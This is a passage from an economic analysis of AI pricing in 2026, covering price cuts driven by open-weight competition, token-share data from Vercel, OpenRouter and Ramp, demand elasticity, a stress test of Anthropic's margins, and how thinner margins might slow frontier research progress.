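OpenAI attributed its price cuts to efficiency. It said that Sol had helped rewrite the software that runs on its chips, reducing the cost of serving Sol by 20%, and had raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. Even if these gains are separate and multiply, they lower the cost per token by only about 30%. That would be enough to explain Terra's 20% price cut but far too little to explain Luna's 80%.

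OpenAI also published these savings for Sol, whose price it did not change. If falling costs alone had set prices, Sol should have become cheaper too. Instead, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the model that competes most directly with cheap open ones. Luna's new input price of 20 cents is close to the 15 cents that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek charged for its cheapest service in October, according to The Dong-A Ilbo. Most likely, cheaper serving made the cuts easier to afford and competition determined which prices OpenAI cut. Luna's serving costs might instead have fallen much further than Sol's, but OpenAI has not published them.

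Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions efficiency and pressure from Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* adds Microsoft, a competitor with closed models, which it promotes as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's.

Closed competitors also help explain Anthropic's price cut for Opus. Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5, but by October OpenAI was also charging $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, half of Opus 5.5's $4. Anthropic would therefore have faced a much cheaper rival even without Moonshot, although OpenAI might have priced Sol higher if open models hadn't existed.

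OpenAI's price range widened over these months. Its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, launched in September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the next version of Sol cost 60% less for input than the July version. Prices should move this way if open models limit what laboratories can charge. A laboratory can charge more for its best model while that model's lead is new, but has to lower prices on weaker models as open ones approach them.

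List prices understate the competition because laboratories also give tokens away. The ChinaTechNews.com article *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) quotes Marty Kausas, head of the customer-support company Pylon, who estimates that one supplier gave his company about $1.6 million worth of free tokens in 2026. Two others gave it $65,000 and $10,000 worth.

### Most of the tokens, little of the money

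Use of open models grew much faster than their revenue. On Vercel, open models' share of all tokens rose from about an eighth in April to more than half in August.

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11–13% | Under 4% | Over 60% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

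The figures up to July come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures and the higher April figure come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

Until June, open models were gaining tokens but hardly any revenue. DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% in April to a quarter in July, mostly in consumer products such as personal assistants, and it took that share mainly from Google. Spending began to shift toward open models in July with Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which compete for long, complex work and cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Almost all of the rise in open models' share of spending went to the makers of those two models.

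Closed laboratories still earned more than before. Total spending on Vercel grew 37% in July, so customers spent $137 for every $100 they had spent in June. About $12 of the $137 went to open models, up from less than $4 in June. Spending on everything else rose from about $96 to $125, or roughly 30%.

Vercel describes the demand for K3 as new rather than diverted because use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly. But Anthropic or OpenAI could still have lost revenue. If all the money spent on open models in August had gone to closed laboratories, their income on Vercel's platform would have been 16% higher. The actual loss could be larger, because customers who switch to a cheaper model spend less in total. It could also be far smaller, because customers might not have bought many of those tokens at closed-model prices.

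Some companies have cut their AI bills by switching to open models. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said in June that it had halved its AI spending by moving staff towards Kimi and GLM models. Others divide work between open and frontier models. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, uses Anthropic's Fable to plan its agents' work, open models to carry it out, and OpenAI's Sol to check the result. The legal AI company Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to call on Fable 5 when a task looks hard.

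Splitting a job between models can save a lot of money even when a frontier model does the hardest part. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, estimated that building a web browser entirely with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would cost a little over $10,000. Splitting the work between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, Composer, cost $1,339. Cursor built one version of Composer, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open Kimi models. The laboratory whose model does the hardest part can still charge a high price per token, but it sells far fewer tokens.

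Customers also switch to cheaper models from the same laboratory. The average price per token on Vercel fell 13.6% in July, almost entirely because customers changed which models they used. OpenAI's average price fell 42% that month because 85% of its extra volume went to its cheapest GPT-5 model. Its price cuts came too late in July to explain the fall. In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 reduced their use of it. The most common replacement was Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price, so Anthropic kept those customers but earned less per token from them.

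A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there, according to Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* cites this weak demand to argue that businesses have reached a limit on what they will pay for quality.

GPT-6 Astra's launch in September is evidence against a fixed limit on what customers will pay. Astra cost twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models on Vercel. In its first 12 days it earned more than twice as much as Fable 5.1, which cost the same. Customers still paid a high price for a lead they valued, and Fable 5's lead over the cheaper Sol and Opus 5 may have been too small to justify its price.

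Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel then fell to about 32% in October, half its August level, according to Clubic. OpenAI's share was nearly 15%, up from about 9% in December. That gain is far smaller than Anthropic's loss, so most of the lost share went to other suppliers, which Clubic does not name. Part of the fall could reflect spending on products that Anthropic doesn't sell. Video and image models had their best month on the platform, and models that sort or score options instead of writing text made up almost a third of requests. In the same month, Anthropic's company-wide run rate rose by 14%.

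### Why Vercel and OpenRouter are not the whole market

The shift is even larger on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, received 48% of requests there between October 5 and 11, according to The Dong-A Ilbo. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, with OpenAI at 18.6%, Google at 17.8% and Anthropic at less than 4%.

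A company with less than 4% of requests can still receive a large share of spending. Liu reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in the month to August were Chinese, but Chinese models led spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

Both platforms overrepresent customers who switch easily. On Vercel, changing models takes one line of code, and developers use OpenRouter largely because it offers so many models. Tunguz points out that someone committed to Claude can buy directly from Anthropic, and that traffic never appears in OpenRouter's rankings. The rankings also leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. Vercel's spending figures value each request at the list price, so they miss negotiated discounts.

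Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the large cloud companies' marketplaces. In late July, those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not offer the new Chinese open-weight models, including K3 and GLM-5.2. To use these models, their customers would have to arrange another supplier, with its own contract and security checks, instead of changing a line of code.

Ramp's payment records cover a broader group of American businesses. *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (Ramp Economics Lab, 2026) reports that 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI in June used platforms serving open models, up from 4.5% in January. Of those businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the typical AI-buying business, and had grown 21% since May. In June, open models seemed to be helping heavy users do more rather than replacing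 the frontier laboratories.

But a few heavy users matter more to revenue than the 5.8% suggests. According to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026), the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Across all the businesses, the average price paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month.

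Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly constant in 2025, even though individual models became much cheaper, because customers kept switching to better ones. In 2026, businesses on Ramp were switching to cheaper models. This looks like a change, though the comparison isn't exact because Ramp and OpenRouter have different customers.

### Sales kept growing after the cuts

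OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly half in the third quarter, even though the lower prices for Luna and Terra applied for two of the three months. This growth is limited evidence of the cuts' effect, because OpenAI also sells subscriptions. Their prices stayed the same, but each subscription now bought more use of Luna and Terra.

Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 47% between the second and third quarters, when K3 and cheaper OpenAI models arrived. But Anthropic had to buy extra computing at short notice, reportedly because demand exceeded its expectations. It wouldn't have needed so much extra capacity if it were losing customers overall, though cheaper rivals may still have slowed its growth.

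Yeni Şafak reported a stronger claim by Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace. After such a cut, use would have to grow tenfold to keep spending level, and the laboratories' surplus could still shrink because of the extra serving cost.

In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Sarah Friar describes price cuts as part of a cycle in which cheaper AI makes more work worth doing, wider use brings in revenue, and the revenue helps pay for better models. If she is right, low prices could even speed up frontier training, provided customers increase their use enough.

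### How much more do customers use when prices fall?

The best available estimate of how demand responds to price comes from Demirer and colleagues, who studied data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. Their preferred method follows daily differences in price between firms that host the same model, which separates the effect of price from that of model quality. They found a price elasticity just above one, meaning that if a host lowered its price by 10%, customers bought slightly over 10% more from it.

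That figure is too high for the market as a whole, because a host that cuts its price takes some of its extra customers from other hosts. Suppose two hosts of the same model each sell 100 units. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 111, but eight of the extra 11 units come from its competitor. Total use rises by only three units, or 1.5%, while the average price falls by about 5%. The elasticity is therefore about 1.1 for the host but only about 0.3 for the market.

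If only one laboratory cuts its prices, it can also win customers from its rivals. In a price war everyone cuts, so the lower figure for the whole market matters more. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the extra use was unlikely to outweigh lower prices across the market in the short run.

The estimate does not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price, since a host may cut its price because demand is low. It also relies mostly on data from open models, which have many hosts, and customers who choose Claude for difficult coding may care less about price.

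*State of AI* (2026), which draws on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, gives a far lower elasticity of about 0.06. Models that cost 10% less had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this compares different models at their usual prices. Expensive models tend to be better and attract customers for that reason, which hides much of the effect of price. The result is better evidence that buyers pay for quality than that cutting a particular model's price would increase its use so little.

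Vercel's figures, by contrast, can make demand seem more sensitive to price than it is. Use there rose 59% in July as the average price fell 13.6%, which would imply an elasticity of about 3. But use had already grown 29% in June without any fall in price. And the average price fell in July because customers chose cheaper models, so the fall was partly a result of what they bought, not a price cut that made them buy more.

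Studies of switching suggest that frontier laboratories had considerable protection from open competitors in 2025. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled nearly 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, according to MIT Sloan, although open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that open models consistently had less than 30% of tokens, despite costing about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Buyers evidently valued things that benchmarks don't capture, such as reliability, or hadn't yet gone to the trouble of switching.

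Demirer and colleagues also found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly drew use away from older Sonnet models, with little effect on other companies. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate fall in the use of other models.

Those results predate K3 and GLM-5.2. The shares on both platforms have since changed so much that the 2025 figures no longer describe how much work customers will give to open models. None of the studies estimates how Anthropic's or OpenAI's total sales would respond to a general price cut in late 2026.

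### If Anthropic had to halve its prices

A stress test on Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 shows why the elasticity matters so much. It halves all the company's prices but keeps serving cost per unit the same and selling cost at just under 20% of revenue. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies use by 2 to the power *e*.

The table gives amounts in billions of dollars. The last column subtracts research compute of $5.9 billion from the surplus.

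| Case | Use | Revenue | Serving cost | Selling cost | Sales surplus | Left after research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.00 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| Half price, elasticity 0 | 1.00 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.2 | −1.8 |
| Half price, elasticity 0.5 | 1.41 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Half price, elasticity 1 | 2.00 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 2.4 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the surplus would only just cover research compute, leaving nothing for salaries or other costs. At 1, revenue would recover fully, but the surplus would still be $2.4 billion smaller. Anthropic would need an elasticity of about 1.4 to bring the surplus back to $10.7 billion, which is higher than Demirer and colleagues found even for individual hosts.

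Anthropic had about $5.5 billion of other costs, including salaries. With those included, its operating loss would grow from $0.7 billion to $3.1 billion at an elasticity of 1, and to $7.2 billion at an elasticity of zero.

Serving took only 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, so making it cheaper would have a limited effect. If prices halved and use didn't rise, even free serving would leave a surplus of only $6.5 billion. Cheaper serving matters more when use grows. If the serving cost per unit halved along with the price, a demand elasticity of 1 would restore the whole surplus.

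With Khan's 90% cut, Anthropic would collect 10 cents for work that used to bring in a dollar and still cost 15 cents to serve. If use rose tenfold, revenue would be unchanged, but a $10.7 billion surplus would become a deficit of the same size. A price cut that deep is only possible if serving also becomes much cheaper.

Anthropic's actual price cuts have been much smaller. If it had lowered all its prices by 20%, as it did for Opus, and use had stayed the same, its surplus would have been $8.1 billion. That would still have paid for research compute and left about $2.2 billion. Use would have had to rise by 32% to restore the original surplus.

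These calculations also assume that Anthropic could serve any extra demand, although it was already short of computing. Doubling use at half price would require another $2.4 billion of computing in six months. Without new chips, Anthropic could take that from research, which would cut research compute by 40%. If it turned customers away instead, it would lose the extra sales and the surplus would stay closer to the $4.2 billion in the table. It could also rent computing at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, but at a price well above the serving cost assumed here.

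## Would thinner margins make laboratories train less, and would that slow progress?

Thinner margins leave a laboratory less money for training, but they also change how much it gains by training a better model. A laboratory whose rivals are catching up, for example, may have more reason than before to train one, even though it has less money to spend.

### Two effects of competition on research

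*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) presents an economic model in which competition can either encourage or discourage research. In the model, two firms share a market. If one has better technology, it earns the full profit and the other earns nothing. If their technology is equally good, both earn something, but they earn less the harder they compete on price.

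A firm that is level with its rivals moves from the shared profit to the leader's profit if it innovates. Fiercer competition shrinks the shared profit, which pushes level firms to do more research so they can pull ahead. A firm that is behind can at best draw level and earn that smaller shared profit, so fiercer competition pushes it to do less research. In data on British firms from 1973 to 1994, patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

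This invented example applies the idea to AI laboratories. A training run costs $600 million, and a laboratory that is behind earns nothing. Surpluses are in millions of dollars a month. The payback time is the cost of the run divided by the extra monthly surplus it brings.

| Market | Level laboratory earns | Leader earns | Payback for pulling ahead | Payback for catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
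| Level laboratories barely compete | 200 | 400 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Level laboratories undercut each other | 50 | 400 | 1.7 months | 12 months |
| An open model also holds down the leader's price | 50 | 250 | 3 months | 12 months |
| The open model follows closely behind the leader | 25 | 125 | 6 months | 24 months |

Suppose a lead lasts four months. A laboratory that is level with its rivals still gains by training in the first three rows, and gains more in the second row than in the first. In the last row, it would earn only $400 million extra from a $600 million training run. A laboratory that has fallen behind would stop training from the second row on.

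A level laboratory has the same incentive to train in the third row as in the first, and the run still pays for itself in three months. But its income over four months falls from $800 million, enough to pay for the next run, to $200 million, so it needs $400 million from investors.

Aghion and colleagues' model leaves this problem out, because its firms can always finance research they expect to pay off. It also assumes that the lagging firm is never more than one step behind, and it includes no competitor that gives its product away. But the frontier laboratories resemble the model's evenly matched firms. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that no closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed in the lead for long.

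### Can a few months' lead pay for a model?

A model usually keeps some of its customers after rivals catch up, so its income falls gradually. If the extra surplus halves every *h* months, the total is about 1.44 × *h* times the first month's amount.

Estimates of *h* differ widely. The typical model on Vercel's platform loses half its use in about six weeks. If its surplus fell at the same rate, it would earn two months' worth of its initial surplus in total, which is less than the three months' worth needed to cover the $600 million run in the third row of the table. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months, and a surplus that faded at that rate would yield nine to 17 months' worth. PitchBook adds that the cost of switching doesn't fade in the same way, because large companies have built Claude Code,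 Anthropic's coding tool, into their software pipelines and compliance procedures.

Neither figure exactly fits the calculation. Vercel's customers can switch models unusually easily, and many of them move to a newer model from the same laboratory, which therefore keeps their business. PitchBook's range is an analyst's judgement about test scores, given without a derivation, and it predates Kimi K3.

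Anthropic's revenue by model age is better evidence. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the September quarter. That is at least $13.6 billion of the quarter's $17.0 billion.

Without the new models, Anthropic would have lost less than $13.6 billion in revenue, because many customers would have kept using the old ones. Assuming the six months run back from the end of September, the older models are those already on sale in the first quarter, when Anthropic's total revenue was $4.7 billion, according to Understanding AI. Revenue from those models fell by at least 28% in half a year, while the company's total revenue more than tripled. Some of that fall came from customers upgrading to the new models, so it overstates how much existing revenue Anthropic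 would have lost without them. But the company would also have missed most of its growth.

At the margins of the first half of 2026, $13.6 billion of quarterly revenue leaves a sales surplus of about $3 billion a month. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research compute in that half-year, so a surplus of that size would take at least roughly two months to cover it.

| Share of the new models' surplus that Anthropic would otherwise have lost | Extra surplus per month | Payback |
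|---|---|---|
| All | $3.0bn | 2 months |
| Half | $1.5bn | 4 months |
| A quarter | $0.75bn | 8 months |

Open models are about four months behind, so if the extra surplus disappears when they catch up, a lead roughly breaks even in the middle row. The calculation leaves out researchers' pay and counts all of that half-year's research as a cost of the new models, though some of it was for later ones. Training can also fail. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the prospectus's warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed." If one run in four failed, a three-month payback would become four months.

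Anthropic orders its computing a year or more ahead, so its orders depend on the lead it expects to have when the capacity arrives. If in July 2026 cheap open models reduced the incentive to train, training might not fall until the second half of 2027.

### What Anthropic did when growth slowed

The third quarter of 2026 offers a partial test. Anthropic's growth slowed, its prices came under pressure and customers complained about its models. It also cut off customers who had broken its rules. Grandhi reports that these customers had supplied around $2 billion, or 5% to 7% of revenue, from January to September, so competition does not explain all of the slowdown.

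Anthropic did not respond by using less computing. Its compute bill rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third, much faster than revenue. The accounts do not show how much of the increase went to research. If serving paying customers took 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, as it did over the first half, then about $3.8 billion went to research and free use. That amount would have fallen in the third quarter only if the cost of serving had more than doubled, to over 36 cents per dollar. That is possible, because Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity to meet demand, but research compute more likely grew.

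This fits the idea that competition encourages research, but other explanations fit equally well. Anthropic had booked much of the capacity long before, and its large cash reserve meant it did not have to choose between research and customers.

Anthropic writes in its prospectus that its success depends on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that each new version of Claude has increased sales. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company itself claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this has little incentive to train less when margins fall, as long as it can pay. But a prospectus is also a sales document, so we would expect Anthropic to say there that it must keep investing.

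Competition can also change what laboratories train for. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it promoted for their cost and speed, according to Observer. If low prices lead laboratories to shift research from more capable models to cheaper ones, progress towards transformative AI could slow even without a cut in research compute. But cheaper models also make experiments cheaper, so the net effect could be to slow progress or speed it up.

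### Companies that stopped competing at the frontier

In 2024, four well-funded companies stopped training frontier models or dropped plans to train them. Money was a factor in every case, but open models were at most part of the reason.

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and trained its own models for Pi, a free chatbot. In March 2024, only weeks after Inflection released a new model, Microsoft hired two of the company's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection had users and funding but no substantial revenue, and it turned to selling software to businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch later that year that the company would no longer try to compete on the next generation of models.

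**Adept** wanted to build AI agents that operate ordinary office software. In June 2024 Amazon hired its founders and licensed its technology. Adept said in its announcement that it would have had to spend much of its attention on fundraising to keep training its own general models. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a company that stopped training such models because the next funding round looked too hard to raise.

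**Character.AI** ran a popular service for talking to invented characters. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Dom Perella, who took over as interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a start-up with a very large budget. The company also said that many more pre-trained models had become available since it started, and that it would use other developers' models more. In this case, the availability of other models, including open ones, reduced the company's reason to train its own.

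Aleph Alpha, a German company, turned in 2024 from building language models to helping businesses and governments use them. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. By his account, the company had a weak incentive to keep building models, and its funding was also small by American standards.

All four were behind the leaders or at risk of falling behind, and the model of Aghion and colleagues predicts that such firms will give up first. Investors did not cover these companies' shortfalls, but they kept funding OpenAI and Anthropic. So the argument that investors will make up for missing revenue holds for some laboratories but not others, and being near the front seems to matter.

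The exits probably slowed the race much less than you would expect from four closures. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, Noam Shazeer of Character.AI became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models, and David Luan of Adept led a research laboratory at Amazon. Much of the talent moved to companies that could pay for more computing than the start-ups could.

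### What laboratories cut first

No frontier laboratory has published a list of what it would cut if money ran short. The best-documented cases of a laboratory cutting back come from OpenAI, and in all of them it was short of computing power or staff time, not cash.

**Free use** is easy to limit. When demand for a new image generator overwhelmed OpenAI's chips in March 2025, the company delayed the free version and temporarily limited use. It could do this without breaking a contract, and it kept serving paying customers. But free users can become paying customers or be shown advertising, so OpenAI gives up future income by turning them away. Anthropic would save little by limiting free use, which made up at most about 7% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026.

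Laboratories can also delay **side products**. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Press reports said the company postponed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Competition led OpenAI to put its main product ahead of other work, including a new source of revenue.

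**Safety research** has also run short of computing. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount. The company was growing quickly at the time, so a lack of money was not the cause, but work that won't bring in revenue soon is an obvious candidate for cuts when money runs short.

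Experiments use far more compute than the final training run of a new model. In one of their calculations in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put training at about a tenth of a laboratory's research compute, drawing on an estimate for OpenAI. On that split, a laboratory that loses 10% of its research compute could cancel the training run, or keep it and do 11% fewer experiments. It would almost certainly keep the run. Outsiders would see the next model arrive on time, but training methods would later improve more slowly.

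Laboratories can delay training for reasons unrelated to money, and such delays are not evidence that price pressure is holding back training. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, although it had more than enough cash to continue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the industry to slow down.

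### Committed computing is hard to cut

A laboratory saves no money by leaving chips idle if it has to pay for them anyway, so fixed contracts change the order in which it cuts spending. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave its SpaceXAI contract early, but its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Grandhi puts Anthropic's fixed or minimum compute commitments at nearly $266 billion, plus about $321 billion of leases that have not started.

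A hypothetical laboratory has $100 million of revenue. It has committed $60 million to computing, $25 million of it for customers and $35 million for research, and it spends $10 million on selling and $30 million on salaries and everything else. If its revenue falls by 20% and its selling cost falls in proportion, it is $18 million short. Shutting down research would not reduce the computing bill, because that money is already committed. To close the gap from its own costs, the laboratory would have to cut the $30 million by 60%.

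The laboratory could also rent out its chips. If they fetched half of what it pays for them, it would have to give up all its research compute and would still be slightly short. Renting out chips works better when computing is scarce and rental prices are high. SpaceXAI leases capacity to Anthropic that it could have used to train its own Grok models.

Fixed commitments protect research compute for a while, so a laboratory short of money first cuts other spending or lets shareholders bear the loss. It cuts research when it places its next order for compute. A long shortage of money would therefore reduce the growth of research compute more than its present level, and the size of the delay depends heavily on that difference.

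### From less computing to slower progress

Whitfill and colleagues link compute to the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks, and an AI agent has a time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the tasks that take those people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

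The model has two parts. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so twice as efficient an algorithm is worth as much as twice the compute. And algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run this gives

**growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + *r* × growth of experimental compute)**

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and *r* measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They take 0.95 for *r* from earlier work on OpenAI. An extra percentage point of growth in experiments is therefore worth almost as much as an extra point of growth in training, so cutting experiments to protect the training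 run only delays the slowdown.

If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. The model predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for larger models that had too little training data for their size. The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but there are only 30 data points, most of the time horizons are inferred from other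 benchmarks, and the trend bends slightly downwards at the top. The researchers do not consider the test decisive.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown means an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the downward bend is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

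These projections concern a slowdown that OpenAI already expected, whatever open models do to its prices. Price pressure would come on top.

### How much delay would less compute cause?

Suppose the best agents have a time horizon of 10 hours, and the milestone is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching it takes four doublings, or 28 months if the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, so suppose it also doubles every seven months.

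| What happens to research compute | Time to the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 28 months | None |
| A 20% cut, then growth at the old rate | 30 months | 2 months |
| A 50% cut, then growth at the old rate | 35 months | 7 months |
| Growth halves for one year, then recovers | 34 months | 6 months |
| Growth halves permanently | 56 months | 28 months |

A one-off cut in research compute delays progress only by the time it takes compute to grow back. In the earlier example, a 20% fall in prices with no change in usage cut a hypothetical laboratory's research compute from 100 to 80. If every frontier laboratory took the same cut once, the milestone would arrive about two months late. A permanent fall in compute growth would cause a much longer delay, because the shortfall would widen every year.

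If capability doubled every four months instead of every seven, the milestone would be 16 months away, and permanently halving compute growth would delay it by another 16 months.

Only a severe shortage of money would halve the growth rate of compute, because chips keep improving. Compute that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. At half that rate, it would double every 14 months and grow 1.8-fold a year. For compute to slow that much when a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, growth in spending on research compute would have to fall from 2.4-fold a year to 1.3-fold. A laboratory whose budget still doubled every year would fall well short of the old trend, but it would keep over 80% of the old growth rate and reach its milestone about six months late.

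The example also assumes that all the leading laboratories lose money at the same time. If only one does, the others reach the milestone on schedule and progress at the frontier hardly slows. The measure covers only software tasks. Transformative AI would also need abilities that METR's tasks do not test, and those may depend on compute more or less strongly than software skills do.

### Better algorithms and AI researchers

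Algorithmic progress can make up for missing compute if it continues when laboratories cut experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it makes a given amount of training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37.

In the study's model, progress in methods comes from experiments, so it slows along with compute. But researchers might find better methods by thinking harder, or copy them from other laboratories' published work. If that kept progress in methods from slowing, the study's own estimates imply that halving the growth of training compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 26% instead of 50%, and the delay in the example would shrink from 28 months to about 10.

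Whitfill and colleagues also tried an intermediate version in which researchers matter as well as compute. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while the growth of compute halved, the time horizon would grow about 45% more slowly, and the delay would be about 23 months. But a laboratory short of money would probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the delay back towards 28 months.

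| What drives better algorithms | Slowdown when compute growth halves | Delay in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor money | 26% | 10 months |
| Compute and a staff that keeps growing | 45% | 23 months |
| Compute alone | 50% | 28 months |

AI systems that do research themselves could make these estimates obsolete. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. They call this assumption contestable and say their results apply only until such a process begins.

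According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amended prospectus, as Rijo quotes it, says Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

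These figures come from a company that was about to sell shares, and the volume of code is a poor measure of research progress. There was no obvious 45-fold speedup in the models' improvement to match the reported 45-fold increase in code. Much of the extra code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before, and researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

AI systems that do research also need computing power. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold over the first nine months of the year. The actual cost is much lower, because Anthropic's gross margin is high. Still, Anthropic now funds a growing part of its research from its compute budget instead of its payroll. A laboratory that lost compute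 would then lose some of its AI researchers as well as some of its experiments, which weakens the assumption that a growing staff can partly offset the loss.

Using AI systems to speed up AI research could make progress more or less sensitive to money, depending on how far those systems have advanced. While experiments remain the bottleneck, extra compute is worth more than before and a shortage of it causes more delay. If AI systems could keep improving themselves on the chips that laboratories already have, a later shortage of money would hardly matter, though a shortage before then would still delay that point.

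## Are investors paying for transformative AI or for ordinary profits?

Investors are probably paying for both, but a share price cannot show how much they are paying for each. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, buyers valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Ordinary profits could justify that price if revenue grew by about 37% a year for five years. But Anthropic also tells investors that AI could change the economy more than electricity did, and several laboratories have raised billions of dollars with little or nothing to sell.

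The proportion matters because a bet on transformative AI may survive thin margins that would put off someone seeking ordinary profits.

### Why an investor might pay for years of losses

A share is a claim on future profits, so a company can be worth a lot while it loses money. When the future is uncertain, investors can multiply each possible payoff by its probability, add up the results and discount them for the wait:

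**expected value today = sum of (probability × payoff) ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ**

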